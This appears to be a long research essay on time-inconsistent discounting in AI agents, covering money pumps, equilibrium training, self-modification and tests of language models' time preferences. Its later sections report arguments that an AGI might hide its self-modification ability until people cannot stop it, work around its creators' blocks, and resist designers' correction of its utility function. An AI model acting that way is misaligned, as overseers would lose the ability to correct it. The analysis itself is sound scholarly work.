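Lattimore and Hutter use a simple environment to show how bad the results of inconsistent weights can be. At each step the agent can either collect a reward and end the game or move on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and none to later ones.

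At the first step, the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it moves on again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, then postpones again when it gets there, so it receives nothing.

At the start, an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to stop at the third step. When it gets there, the reward of 3/4 is worth more than the next reward discounted by one step, 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72, so it stops as planned.

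Programs that play chess and similar games have long searched a fixed number of moves ahead, so their horizon shifts forward as the game progresses. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency still seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. Whether an inconsistent objective causes trouble therefore depends on the environment.

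Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested a simulated planner for this kind of postponement. The planner could take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for six steps to earn 1,000. With one setting of hyperbolic weights, it took the 4 at each of 200 steps while always planning to start towards the 1,000 at the next step. With exponential weights, or weights that depended on its age, it always followed its plans.

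At the setting the paper reports (*k* = 1.8), setting off at once for the 1,000 is worth about 100 to the agent, while taking the 4 first and then setting off is worth about 89. An exact planner with those weights would therefore have set off at once. The paper's planner estimated values by random sampling, so search error or a difference between the paper and the code may have contributed to the delay.

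### How much a small inconsistency can cost

A computer rounds its numbers, so even exponential weights will be slightly inconsistent in practice. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small errors of this kind can do only limited damage. They define the distance *D(j, k)* between the weights used at steps *j* and *k* as the sum of the differences between them, over all the dates that are still to come at both steps. If no single reward exceeds 1, then the loss, judged by the agent's first list of weights, is at most:

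*ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)*

Step *t* is when the rest of the best original plan is worth at most *ε* to the agent at the start. If any two lists differ by 0.001 in total and only the first 100 steps matter, the agent loses at most about 0.1, or a tenth of the largest possible single reward.

In general, this bound can't be improved much. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which all the lists are equally far apart and the agent loses nearly as much as the bound allows. The bound also guarantees little for the agent that looks two steps ahead, because each of its lists differs from the previous one by a full unit. It is more useful to a designer who cuts off a consistent list of weights to save computation, since the loss is small if the cut is far enough away.

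### Testing calendar weights on Atari games

In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues trained game-playing agents to discount future rewards hyperbolically. A hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential curves, so the agent learns each action's value at several exponential rates at once and combines these values in fixed shares. Because the shares stay fixed, the agent measures delay from the current step each time it acts.

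Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, made this method consistent by changing the shares as time passes. At step *t*, each rate *γ* has a share proportional to its original share times *γᵗ*. If two rates, 0.5 and 0.9, start with equal shares, the share of the 0.9 rate rises to about 95 per cent after five steps. The calculation has the same form as updating beliefs about an unknown hazard.

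The experiment compared the consistent agent with four others on 50 Atari games, with three training runs of 10 million steps for each game. The hyperbolic agents all used ten discount rates and *k* = 0.05.

| Compared with an agent that | Has a clock | Consistent agent scored higher | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts delay afresh | no | 39 of 50 games | 18.1% |
| counts delay afresh | yes | 33 of 50 games | 8.0% |
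| uses one exponential rate, 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 games | 51.3% |
| learns ten rates but acts on the most patient | no | 36 of 50 games | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of consistency, because its two agents receive the same information and differ only in their weights. If they were equally good, the consistent one would win at least 33 of 50 games about one time in 60. The clock itself seems to account for a good part of the larger gain in the first row.

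But the scores are points, with each reward capped, and do not measure how often an agent abandoned a plan. The consistent agent may have won partly because it became more patient. With *k* = 0.05, an agent that measures delay from the current step always values a reward one step away at about 95 per cent of an immediate one. For an agent that measures delay from the start, this figure rises to about 99 per cent by step 100 and 99.9 per cent by step 1,000. The last row of the table suggests that patience is not the whole explanation, since the consistent agent usually beat one that was patient throughout. That agent had no clock, though, so the clock may explain the difference. Moghimi and colleagues also left out five especially difficult games, and they do not claim to have the best available scores.

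The word "reversal" can be confusing, as in another of their experiments. An agent invests 100 and can either buy one goal for 100 halfway through or try to reach a goal that costs 150 at the end and is worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, an agent with hyperbolic weights bought the early goal 44 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for an exponential agent. Over 10 periods, the figures were 28 and 26 per cent. Moghimi and colleagues describe this as a preference reversal, but both agents were following the policies that were best at the start. The difference may also come from how steeply the agents discounted, rather than from the shape of the discount curve. The exponential agent had a discount factor of 0.99, but one with a factor of about 0.9765 would weigh the two goals in the same ratio as the hyperbolic agent did over 30 periods.

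### Objectives that penalise risk

Even without discounting, an objective that penalises risk can make an agent change its plan after a chance event. One common objective of this kind is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. The example below uses the worst half to keep the arithmetic simple.

A coin toss pays the agent 8 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Either way, the agent then chooses between 4 for certain and a second coin toss that pays 10 or nothing. There are four plans:

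| After heads | After tails | Possible totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 4 | Take 4 | 12, 4 | 4 |
| Take 4 | Gamble | 12, 0 or 10 | 5 |
| Gamble | Take 4 | 8 or 18, 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 8 or 18, 0 or 10 | 4 |

The best plan is to take the 4 after heads and gamble after tails. At the start, the worst half of the outcomes under this plan consists of everything that can follow tails, so the agent considers the average of those outcomes, which is 5. If the coin lands tails and the agent applies the same measure to what remains, the worst half of the gamble is the outcome in which it gets nothing. It therefore takes the certain 4, departing from its plan even though it knew from the start that the coin might land tails.

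To repair this, designers can rewrite the measure in terms of a target. If *G* is the agent's total and *τ* is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, then:

*CVaR(G) = the highest value, over all targets b, of b − (1/τ) × E[max(b − G, 0)]*

The last part of the formula is the agent's average shortfall from *b*. In the example, *τ* is 1/2 and a target of *b* = 10 is best. Under the best plan, the agent falls 10 short of this target in a quarter of cases, so the average shortfall is 2.5 and the value is 10 − 2 × 2.5 = 5, as in the table.

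The agent then keeps the target and a running total of what it has earned. After heads it has 8, so it needs only 2 more. Taking the 4 is certain to be enough, while gambling leaves it 1 short on average. After tails it still needs 10. Taking the 4 leaves it 6 short, while gambling leaves it 5 short on average. It therefore takes the 4 after heads and gambles after tails, as it planned. An agent without the running total could not treat the two cases differently, because it would see the same choice in both.

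Moghimi and colleagues credit this use of a running total to a 2011 paper by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, and extend it to any non-increasing discount weights and a larger family of risk measures. When the agent discounts, it rescales the running total at each step to keep past and future rewards in the same units. It chooses the target by comparing many possible starting values.

The repair works only if the agent keeps its original target. If it chose a new target after tails, it would again prefer the certain 4. Tracking the running total therefore works like resolute choice, because the fixed target preserves the agent's original attitude to risk. With the target fixed, the agent maximises the average of a function of its total, as expected utility theory requires.

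Another weakness of pure conditional value at risk is that once an agent has passed its target and can no longer fall short, it is indifferent to what happens next. It might pass up a reward even when collecting it has no downside. It also gets no learning signal, so Moghimi and colleagues recommend giving a little weight to the ordinary average as well.

A designer can also apply the risk measure one stage at a time, working backwards. In the example, the agent would plan to take the 4 after either result and would then do so, but its plan would be worth 4 by the original measure instead of 5. Kreps and Porteus's theory and its successors use this approach.

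### Training toward an equilibrium

Calendar weights and fixed targets both hold the agent to the objective it had at the start. The main alternative is to let the objective change and train the agent to plan for those changes, as a sophisticated agent would. Its policy is then an equilibrium between successive selves, meaning that the agent cannot do better at any step, judged by its weights at that step, by changing only its action at that step.

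Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the three approaches can be compared. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. At step 2, it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. At step 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

| Agent | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
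|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Equilibrium | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Keeps its first weights | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent continues because it expects to earn 3 at the last step, then takes the 3 at step 2 instead. The equilibrium agent foresees this and stops at once. The agent that keeps its first weights does better than the equilibrium agent by the standards of both steps, and McClennen's case for resolute choice is strongest in this situation. But holding the agent to its first weights is a mistake if the weights at step 2 are a better guide to what its designers want.

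Another difficulty with equilibrium training is that there may be more than one equilibrium. The earlier agent that looks two steps ahead and always postpones is an example. If it expects to stop at step 2, it should move on at step 1. If it expects to move on at step 2, it should stop at step 1 and take the 1/2. It can therefore settle on stopping at every odd step, which earns 1/2, or at every even step, which earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium always exists under their assumptions, but they see the need to choose between equilibria as another reason to use consistent weights.

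Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, developed an algorithm for finding such an equilibrium by trial and error. It alternates between two tasks:

1. With its predictions about its own future behaviour held fixed, the agent improves its policy. This part is an ordinary, time-consistent learning problem, because the algorithm adds a correction to the reward that accounts for the later selves.
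2. With the policy held fixed, the agent relearns what will follow from it.

If the answers to the two tasks stop changing, the policy is an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues prove that the second task converges under certain assumptions, but their evidence that the whole procedure works comes from simulations.

Guo and colleagues tested their method on two investment problems whose equilibria they could calculate. In the first, an investor wants a high average return with a low variance. This objective is time-inconsistent because variance measures the spread around the return the investor currently expects, which changes as prices move. With the numbers in the simulation, the equilibrium is to keep about 0.44 units of money in the risky asset, whatever the investor's wealth. After 10,000 practice runs, the learned policy closely matched this equilibrium. The learner had a large advantage,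 though, because it was given the exact form of the solution and only had to find the numbers.

In the second problem, a fund manager tries to follow a market index and discounts future errors by a mixture of two exponential curves. The learned policy again came close to the equilibrium, this time using neural networks for some parts of the solution and known formulas for others. But the results varied more between training runs than they did with a single exponential discount rate. This suggests that an inconsistent objective can be harder to learn from even when the algorithm accounts for the inconsistency. It is still unclear how well the method would work in an environment whose equilibrium nobody has calculated.

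### Policies that are optimal given themselves

A learning algorithm can also lead to something like an equilibrium without anyone intending it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy, such as one containing a predictor. These learners estimate how much reward follows each action and favour the action with the highest estimate.

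"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" (Bell et al., 2021) studies value-based reinforcement learners in environments that can depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. It proves that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. A ratifiable policy need not be the best one available.

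Newcomb's problem shows the difference. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can take it alone, or take it along with a second box that contains $1,000. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills it with the same probability, by running a separate copy of the policy. The average reward is then:

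*1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)*

The agent's average payoff is highest when *p*, its probability of taking one box, is 1. But for any *p*, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average than taking one, because the predictor responds to the policy and not to the particular action. A value-based learner therefore learns to take both boxes more and more often, until it earns only $1,000. For the same reason, it would learn to refuse to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging.

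Such an agent's behaviour need not be dynamically inconsistent. Like a sophisticated agent, it ends up with a policy it has no wish to depart from, although another would have left it better off. In some environments, however, it never settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that a learner may be unable to converge to it. For instance, if a predictor punishes whichever action the agent is more likely to take, each action becomes less attractive as the agent learns to favour it.

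An algorithm that compares whole policies by the total reward they earn would learn to take one box. It might run the agent for many episodes with *p*, the probability of taking one box, at 0.5, then for many more at 0.6, and keep the change because the average reward rises by $99,900. Updateless decision theory also chooses between whole policies, but it reasons from a prior instead of running trials.

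Standard policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly and may use the reward for a whole episode, but they do not necessarily measure everything that changes when the policy changes. They make an action more likely if higher rewards followed it than followed the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, they would usually credit the agent's own action and ignore the policy's effect on the predictor, which would push the agent toward taking both boxes. They would avoid this if they also gave credit to the choice made by the predictor's copy of the agent.

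### Why the trained network may differ from its objective

The theorem about discount weights applies to an agent that maximises its objective. Training only selects a network that scored well in the training situations, and networks with different preferences may score equally well in them.

Suppose designers train a network with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, and every choice in training is between a reward now and another one step later. A network that learned the intended weights would multiply the later reward by 0.9, and so would a network that learned beta-delta weights with *β* = 0.9 and *δ* = 1. The two networks would make the same choices during training and earn the same reward, so training would not favor either.

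The exponential and beta-delta networks would differ when both rewards were distant. Offered 100 at step 10 or 105 at step 11, the exponential network would prefer the 100 both at the start and at step 10. The beta-delta network would plan to wait for the 105, then take the 100 when it became available. The designers could have avoided this by including choices between distant rewards in training and checking whether the network kept to its plans. But no finite set of training choices covers every case, so the network might still depart from its plans in unfamiliar ones.

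A network may also learn rules that earn reward without weighing delays. The discount factor is part of the learning algorithm, and designers often adjust it to make training more stable, without any view on how the agent should value time. If rewards in training always came from finishing the nearest task, a habit of doing so would be enough, and that habit need not imply any particular ranking of rewards at different times in other situations. Conversely, a network trained on an inconsistent objective may never encounter a situation in which the inconsistency would change its behaviour.

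### Language models

Developers who use reinforcement learning on language models often give a single reward for a finished answer and do not discount it across the steps of that answer. This objective is time-consistent because the reward has the same weight at every step. But it covers only the steps within one answer or task, so it does not determine how the model would rank payments on different dates or whether it would keep to a plan across several conversations.

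Moghimi and colleagues tested their methods on games and simulated investments, and Guo and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated investments, so neither set of results shows how these remedies would affect a language model. The method that performed best on Atari also works only for value-based learners with a fixed set of possible actions. Moghimi and colleagues suggest further work on policy-gradient methods, which developers generally use on language models.

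Cullen and colleagues did apply DReST to language models, but it does not train a model to keep to its plans. It may even conflict with one of the remedies here. If designers let the agent see a running record of the trajectory lengths it had already chosen, it would no longer have a reason to choose lengths at random.

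## Whether exploitation and self-modification remove inconsistency

An agent that has inconsistent preferences after training may not keep them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to act like the rational agents of economic theory unless their designers take steps to prevent it.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the expected utility theorem to argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste all her time and fuel driving in circles. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses, but markets and evolution put pressure only on those that somebody already exploits. Omohundro argues that an AI system that can rewrite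 itself would also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and would remove them if doing so took few enough resources.

Unlike the driver, the hyperbolic discounter has a ranking without cycles on any single day, and it maximises expected utility by that day's weights. But its rankings on different days conflict. To extend the argument to time inconsistency, we have to show that this conflict harms the agent and that the agent or its environment will remove it. Other agents might exploit the conflict, or the agent might want to bind its future self even if nobody exploits it.

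### A money pump that takes a month

On day 0, the discounter from the earlier example (*k* = 0.2) prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, but by day 30 it prefers the $100. Suppose it starts with a right to the $100.

1. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange this for a right to the $110, for a fee of one cent. The agent accepts.
2. On day 30, the trader offers to exchange it back for another cent. The agent accepts and collects $100.

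The agent has paid two cents to end up with what it had at the start. The trader could have charged up to about $9.32 in total, because on day 0 the agent values the later payment at $0.99 more than the earlier one, and on day 30 it values the $100 at $8.33 more than the $110.

The trader can do this only once with each pair of payments, because the agent's ranking of them changes only once. The pressure on the agent therefore depends on how many related decisions it faces. An agent that makes only one decision cannot lose money this way, but one that makes millions of similar trades could lose a great deal.

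The pump also works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated agent knows on day 0 that it would pay a second fee on day 30 to switch back. The first trade would leave it with the $100 it already has, minus two fees, so it refuses. The trader earns nothing, but the agent still discounts hyperbolically and still won't get the $110.

A naive agent with a good memory could protect itself by making it a rule never to pay to get back the $100 it had paid to give up. This resembles Petersen's rule for incomplete preferences, but it is harder to follow because on day 30 the discounter strictly prefers the $100.

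Ordinary markets may also protect the agent from exploitation. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will treat money as an exponential discounter would. Suppose the agent can borrow on day 30 at 5 per cent a day. Instead of paying the trader, it can keep its right to the $110, borrow $100 and repay $105 the next day, which leaves it $5 better off. Borrowing makes this particular money pump unprofitable, but it doesn't change the agent's preferences, and the agent may still spend the $100 on something it had planned to do without.

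Outsiders can take advantage of an inconsistent agent without trading with it. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) models a present-biased agent that works towards a reward through a network of tasks and may start on one route but finish by another. The paper asks when an outsider could add or delete a few tasks to make the agent reach the reward by a route the outsider has chosen. This isn't a money pump, because the agent need not lose money.

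### What a binding commitment is worth

The agent may want to change even without a trader. Suppose that on day 30 it can choose between the two payments. If it is sophisticated, it expects to take the $100, which it values on day 0 at $14.29. If it could bind itself to wait, it would get the $110, which it values on day 0 at $15.28.

The agent would give up as much as $7.14 of the later $110 payment for a commitment it couldn't escape, because a guaranteed $102.86 on day 31 is also worth $14.29 on day 0 (102.86 / 7.2 = 14.29).

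So foresight protects the agent from the trader but not from someone who sells commitments. A seller could charge $7, leaving the agent with $103 when it could have had $110 by waiting. This may not be exploitation by Omohundro's definition, since the agent gets something it values. The agent would still do better if it could bind itself for free, for example by rewriting its own discounting.

A naive agent has no such motive. It expects to wait for the $110 anyway, so it would pay nothing for a commitment and sees nothing in itself to repair. This is a serious gap in the argument that exploitation leads to self-modification, because only agents that don't know they are inconsistent lose money to the trader. The naive agent would first have to learn that it changes its mind. An AI system with accurate records of its past trades might learn this quickly, but only if it used the records to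 predict its own behaviour.

Designers also cannot tell from a discount curve which kind of agent they have. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes several ways to formalise what it means for an agent to "use" hyperbolic discounting, a complication that does not arise with exponential discounting.

### What the rewritten agent would be like

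Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of the rewrite. Their agent starts with a discount factor of 1 / (1 + *t*), where *t* is the delay from the present. It replaces this with 1 / (1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the time since the rewrite. As a payment gets closer, *t* falls and *m* rises by the same amount, so the payment's weight stays the same as it was at the rewrite.

With *k* = 0.2, the factor becomes 1 / (1 + 0.2(*t* + *m*)). The table shows how the agent values the two payments on day 30.

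| Agent | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 | It takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewrote itself | 100.00 | 91.67 | $100 |
| Rewrote itself on day 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| Rewrote itself on day 26 | 55.56 | 55.00 | $100 |

These are date-based weights of the kind that Lattimore and Hutter proved consistent, so the agent will keep its plans from then on without becoming an exponential discounter. It may still be impatient, because by day 26 it already prefers the $100, and a rewrite on that day makes the preference permanent. Self-modification preserves the ranking the agent has when it rewrites itself, so it can't recover the plan from a month earlier.

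The rewrite seems to conflict with another of Omohundro's claims, that AI systems will protect their utility functions from change because the best way to maximise a utility is to keep trying to maximise it. Omohundro allows a few exceptions, including one he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent gives itself a taste for retaliation and lets others see it to deter attacks. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this exception by treating the agent's later selves as other agents whose behaviour it wants to influence.

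It is also unclear whether the rewrite counts as a change of goals. If the agent keeps the rule "divide by 1 plus 0.2 times the delay", its ranking of the two payments will change, so it has to change the rule to keep the ranking. Omohundro expects agents to preserve their goals because they want their present goals achieved, and that reason favours keeping the ranking.

### Why an agent might leave itself alone

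Miller and Yampolskiy agree that an inconsistent agent would want its later self to follow its present weights, but they are less sure that it would rewrite itself. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across a wide range of tasks, and warn researchers not to assume that a rational AGI would be time-consistent. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete, reflexive and transitive and it takes the action it most prefers. An agent can meet this standard every day and still disagree with its later self, just as two rational people can disagree with each other.

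They add that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is a weak argument, because training isn't equally likely to produce every discount function, even though there may be many more inconsistent ones than consistent ones. Giving every date the same weight, for example, is consistent and is about as simple as a rule can be.

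Their reasons for doubting that the agent would rewrite itself are more varied. Its creators may have blocked such changes, though Omohundro had already argued that a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate agent to run the forbidden program. The agent may also dislike changing itself, or find that the change would upset its other goals. It may hide its ability to modify itself until people can no longer stop it. If it were racing to claim resources across an expanding universe, delaying even a few nanoseconds for the rewrite might lose it too many of them. These last two reasons only postpone the rewrite, which matters mainly because the agent's ranking may change in the meantime.

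Relativity raises another difficulty, because the new discount factor depends on the time since the rewrite, and clocks moving at different speeds measure that time differently. If an AGI sent a copy of itself to another star, the two might want different things when the copy returned. A later self that was only partly bound could also travel at high speed to change how much time had passed for it.

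Most important for consistency, the agent might bind its later self without changing its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine it leaving the later self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information. The later self would know that its predecessor was better placed to decide, so it might follow the instructions it inherited. This is risky because a weaker agent may make bad decisions, and nobody can write instructions for every situation.

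A binding of this kind also leaves the later self with a reason to escape. On day 30, an agent that must wait for the $110 values it at $91.67, so it would pay up to $8.33 to be free to take the $100. If someone will release it at that price, the binding was worth nothing, and a sophisticated agent would have known this on day 0. This problem is worse for a self-improving agent, which would have to design a binding that its more capable successor couldn't escape. Rewriting the weights avoids the problem because the later self then wouldn't want to escape.

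An agent that can neither rewrite nor bind itself can still plan around its later choices by following an equilibrium policy of the kind Lattimore and Hutter describe, though it gives up some value by its present standards.

### What formal models of self-modification assume

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would leave its own goals alone. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives the top score whatever happens. They compare three agents:

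- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It types the command, because every future will then get the top score.
- An "ignorant" agent judges by its current utility function, but predicts its later actions as if the command would not affect them. It is indifferent, so it may ruin itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent judges by its current utility function and predicts the effect correctly. It leaves the command alone, because its later self would play worse chess.

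Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will make only harmless changes to itself. It may alter its program, but it will keep choosing actions that are best by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had similarly concluded that a self-modifying agent would change neither its utility function nor its temporal discount.

The 2016 proof assumes a constant discount factor, so the agent's later judgements already agree with its earlier ones. Suppose instead that an otherwise realistic agent discounts hyperbolically and measures delay from the current day. If it doesn't modify itself, it will end up with the $100, which it values at $14.29 on day 0. It could get the $110, which it values at $15.28, by making its later selves keep its day-0 discount weights. It therefore changes its utility function for the same reason that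 a consistent agent protects its own. The ignorant agent is close to the naive discounter, since both expect their later selves to follow the current plan.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and knows what each change will do. They suggest relaxing the second assumption. A trained network may have no line of code that contains its discount rate, and an attempt to edit the rate could go wrong. If the edit had more than about a 6.5 per cent chance of leaving the agent with nothing, the discounter would do better by its own standards not to make it. With many such choices ahead, it would have more to gain from the edit but also more to lose if the edit failed.

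Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. An agent with frozen discount weights would likewise resist correction, and would keep to its plans even when its designers had come to regret them.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the aims that writers commonly expect almost any rational agent to have. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not forbid giving the goal up. On this view, the agent has not failed to pursue the goal before dropping it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

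This describes the discounter well on day 30. It takes the $100 because that is what it wants most by then. The argument is less convincing for day 0, when the agent wants the $110, knows that it won't wait, and may be able to make itself wait without giving anything up. If it does nothing, it passes up a way to get something it wants at that time.

In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter argued that AI systems may well judge all later states by the values they hold at the start. The commenter thought that people are roughly like this and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. If so, such systems will protect their starting values. But this assumes the point at issue, because a discounter that measures delay from the present each time it chooses doesn't judge later states by its original discount weights.

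### The debate about convergent rationality

Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that already examines its own reasoning and acts on what it finds. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, asks whether other AI systems would come to do the same. The convergent rationality thesis is that they would, given enough capability and enough pressure to perform well.

Krueger suspects that the thesis is wrong, at least in its strong form. A program that learns to classify images could score 100 per cent if every test image belonged to the same class. A fully rational agent that cared only about its score would try to change the test, but ordinary learning programs don't seem to, even when they have the opportunity. Designers can also make an agent short-sighted or give it a faulty model of the world. Krueger guesses that an imperfectly rational agent will sometimes try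 to improve itself, but that it can't get past certain limits unless it started beyond them. The naive discounter may face such a limit, since it has no reason to acquire foresight about itself until it already has some.

Limits of this kind may be less secure than they look. OpenAI reported that a simulated walking robot, whose controller had no memory, sometimes seemed to store information in the position of its arms. An agent without a clock or a record of its plans might similarly learn to store the time or its plans in its surroundings. It could then follow a plan that its designers thought it could not remember.

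Other participants thought the pressure would come from people. Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah expected designers to build goal-directed agents because such agents are useful, and Shah thought the expected utility theorem did not support the thesis. Abram Demski argued that even a 1 per cent chance that the thesis is true has most of the same practical implications as certainty, so anyone whose safety plan relies on an agent staying irrational needs strong evidence that it will.

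Krueger and Shah also argued about time inconsistency itself, at first with different agents in mind. Krueger described a system that looks a million years ahead and no further, and suggested that it might be irrational in a sense while being extremely competent. Shah, who was thinking of an agent whose horizon is a fixed date, saw nothing irrational in it. Krueger meant an agent that always looks the same distance ahead. Shah agreed that such an agent is time-inconsistent, and that it seems both less rational and less competent.

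With a horizon of a million years, however, the inconsistency would hardly ever affect a decision. The weights the agent gives to future days change only at the far edge of the horizon, where each passing day brings one more day into view. The agent would have little to gain by removing the inconsistency, and a trader would have to wait a very long time to exploit it. Even a highly capable agent could therefore stay inconsistent.

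### Whether training rewards the change

Training can correct an agent's inconsistency even if the agent is unaware of it. If breaking plans lowers the reward, a learning algorithm will favour policies that keep them. But training has to include situations in which the inconsistency lowers the agent's reward, and the algorithm has to be able to change the part of the agent that causes the inconsistency.

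In Atari experiments by Moghimi and colleagues, a consistent agent outscored a matched inconsistent one in most games, which suggests that inconsistent agents may often gain from becoming consistent. But the researchers chose both agents' discounting in advance. The inconsistent agent stayed inconsistent as it learned, because learning could not change its rule for combining future rewards.

What an agent learns in training also depends on how the designers count the reward. Suppose they put the discounter through many rounds with the trader and reward it for the total money it ends up with, whatever the date. An agent that switches twice earns $99.98, one that refuses every trade earns $100, and one that makes the first trade and then waits earns $109.99. Training would favour waiting, so the agent would learn patience as well as consistency. If the designers left out the second trade, the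 agent could never abandon its plan to wait, so it could not learn from the training to keep to a plan.

More capable language models are not obviously closer to the exponential discounter of economic theory. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that as models got larger, hyperbolic curves fitted their choices about delayed money better and exponential curves fitted them worse.

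## What tests of language models show

*Utility Engineering* fitted its curves to choices that each model made at a single point in time, so it did not test whether a model would change its choice as a payment approached.

Researchers can test a language model's preferences over time in three ways:

- **One-sitting questions** ask the model to choose between rewards with different delays, and so measure the shape of its discounting.
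- **Follow-up questions** offer the same dated payments again when the earlier one is due, as Halevy did to test his students' time consistency.
- **Long episodes** start an agent on a task and give it repeated chances to stop early. They show what the agent does, but an early stop is a broken plan only if the agent had planned to go on.

Researchers have mostly used one-sitting questions, which are cheap and easy to compare with results from people.

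### What one sitting can reveal

Choices made in one sitting can reveal inconsistency only if preferences are time-invariant, and a language model's preferences can be time-invariant automatically. Suppose a researcher offers a model $100 today or $105 in a week, then makes the same offer four weeks later in a new conversation. If neither prompt gives the date and the developer has not changed the model, the two prompts are identical. The model has no memory of the first conversation, so it gives the same answer apart from random variation.

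If this model takes the $100 today but prefers $105 in five weeks to $100 in four, its advance choice will conflict with its choice on the day. However, it makes these choices in two unrelated conversations. An agent on a long task usually has more information. Its context, the text it processes before each decision, may include the date, its earlier plan and a record of its work so far. Reading that it had decided to wait for the $105 might lead it to keep waiting. Questions asked in one sitting leave out this information, so they cannot by themselves show whether such an agent would abandon its plans.

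### Choices between stated delays

In 2023, Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Both models were less patient than people, and GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward no matter how much larger the later one was. The models were more patient when the questions were in German or Mandarin, languages that mark the future tense weakly.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard textbook test of hyperbolic discounting. It offers a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. People often take the $100 in the first choice and the $110 in the second. The researchers gave each model the pair of questions 100 times. GPT-4 gave the rational answers every time, so it never showed this reversal. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the human pattern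 every time, and Llama 3 70B did so 93 times.

A hundred identical answers from one model show that it responds to this prompt in a fixed way, so they are not equivalent to identical answers from a hundred people. A different prompt might produce a different response. The prompt also contained both questions, so a model could have recognised the famous pair even though the instructions said to treat them separately. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

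Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers across six questions about preferences, of which only this one concerned time. Bini and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers train such models on human feedback. The models' answers became only modestly more rational when the researchers first told them to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility.

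The shape of a model's discounting can also be misleading. *Artificial Finance* (2025) describes a way to estimate a model's present bias, *β*, and its long-run discount factor, *δ*, from two answers. The model states the amount *X* in one year, and the amount *Y* in ten years, that it would consider as good as $100 today. Under the beta-delta formula:

*100 = β × δ × X* and *100 = β × δ¹⁰ × Y*

Dividing one equation by the other gives *δ⁹ = X / Y*, and either equation then gives *β*. If a model answers $110 and $200, *δ* is about 0.94 and *β* is about 0.97, so the model seems slightly present-biased. But someone who forgot to compound interest of 10 per cent a year would give the same answers.

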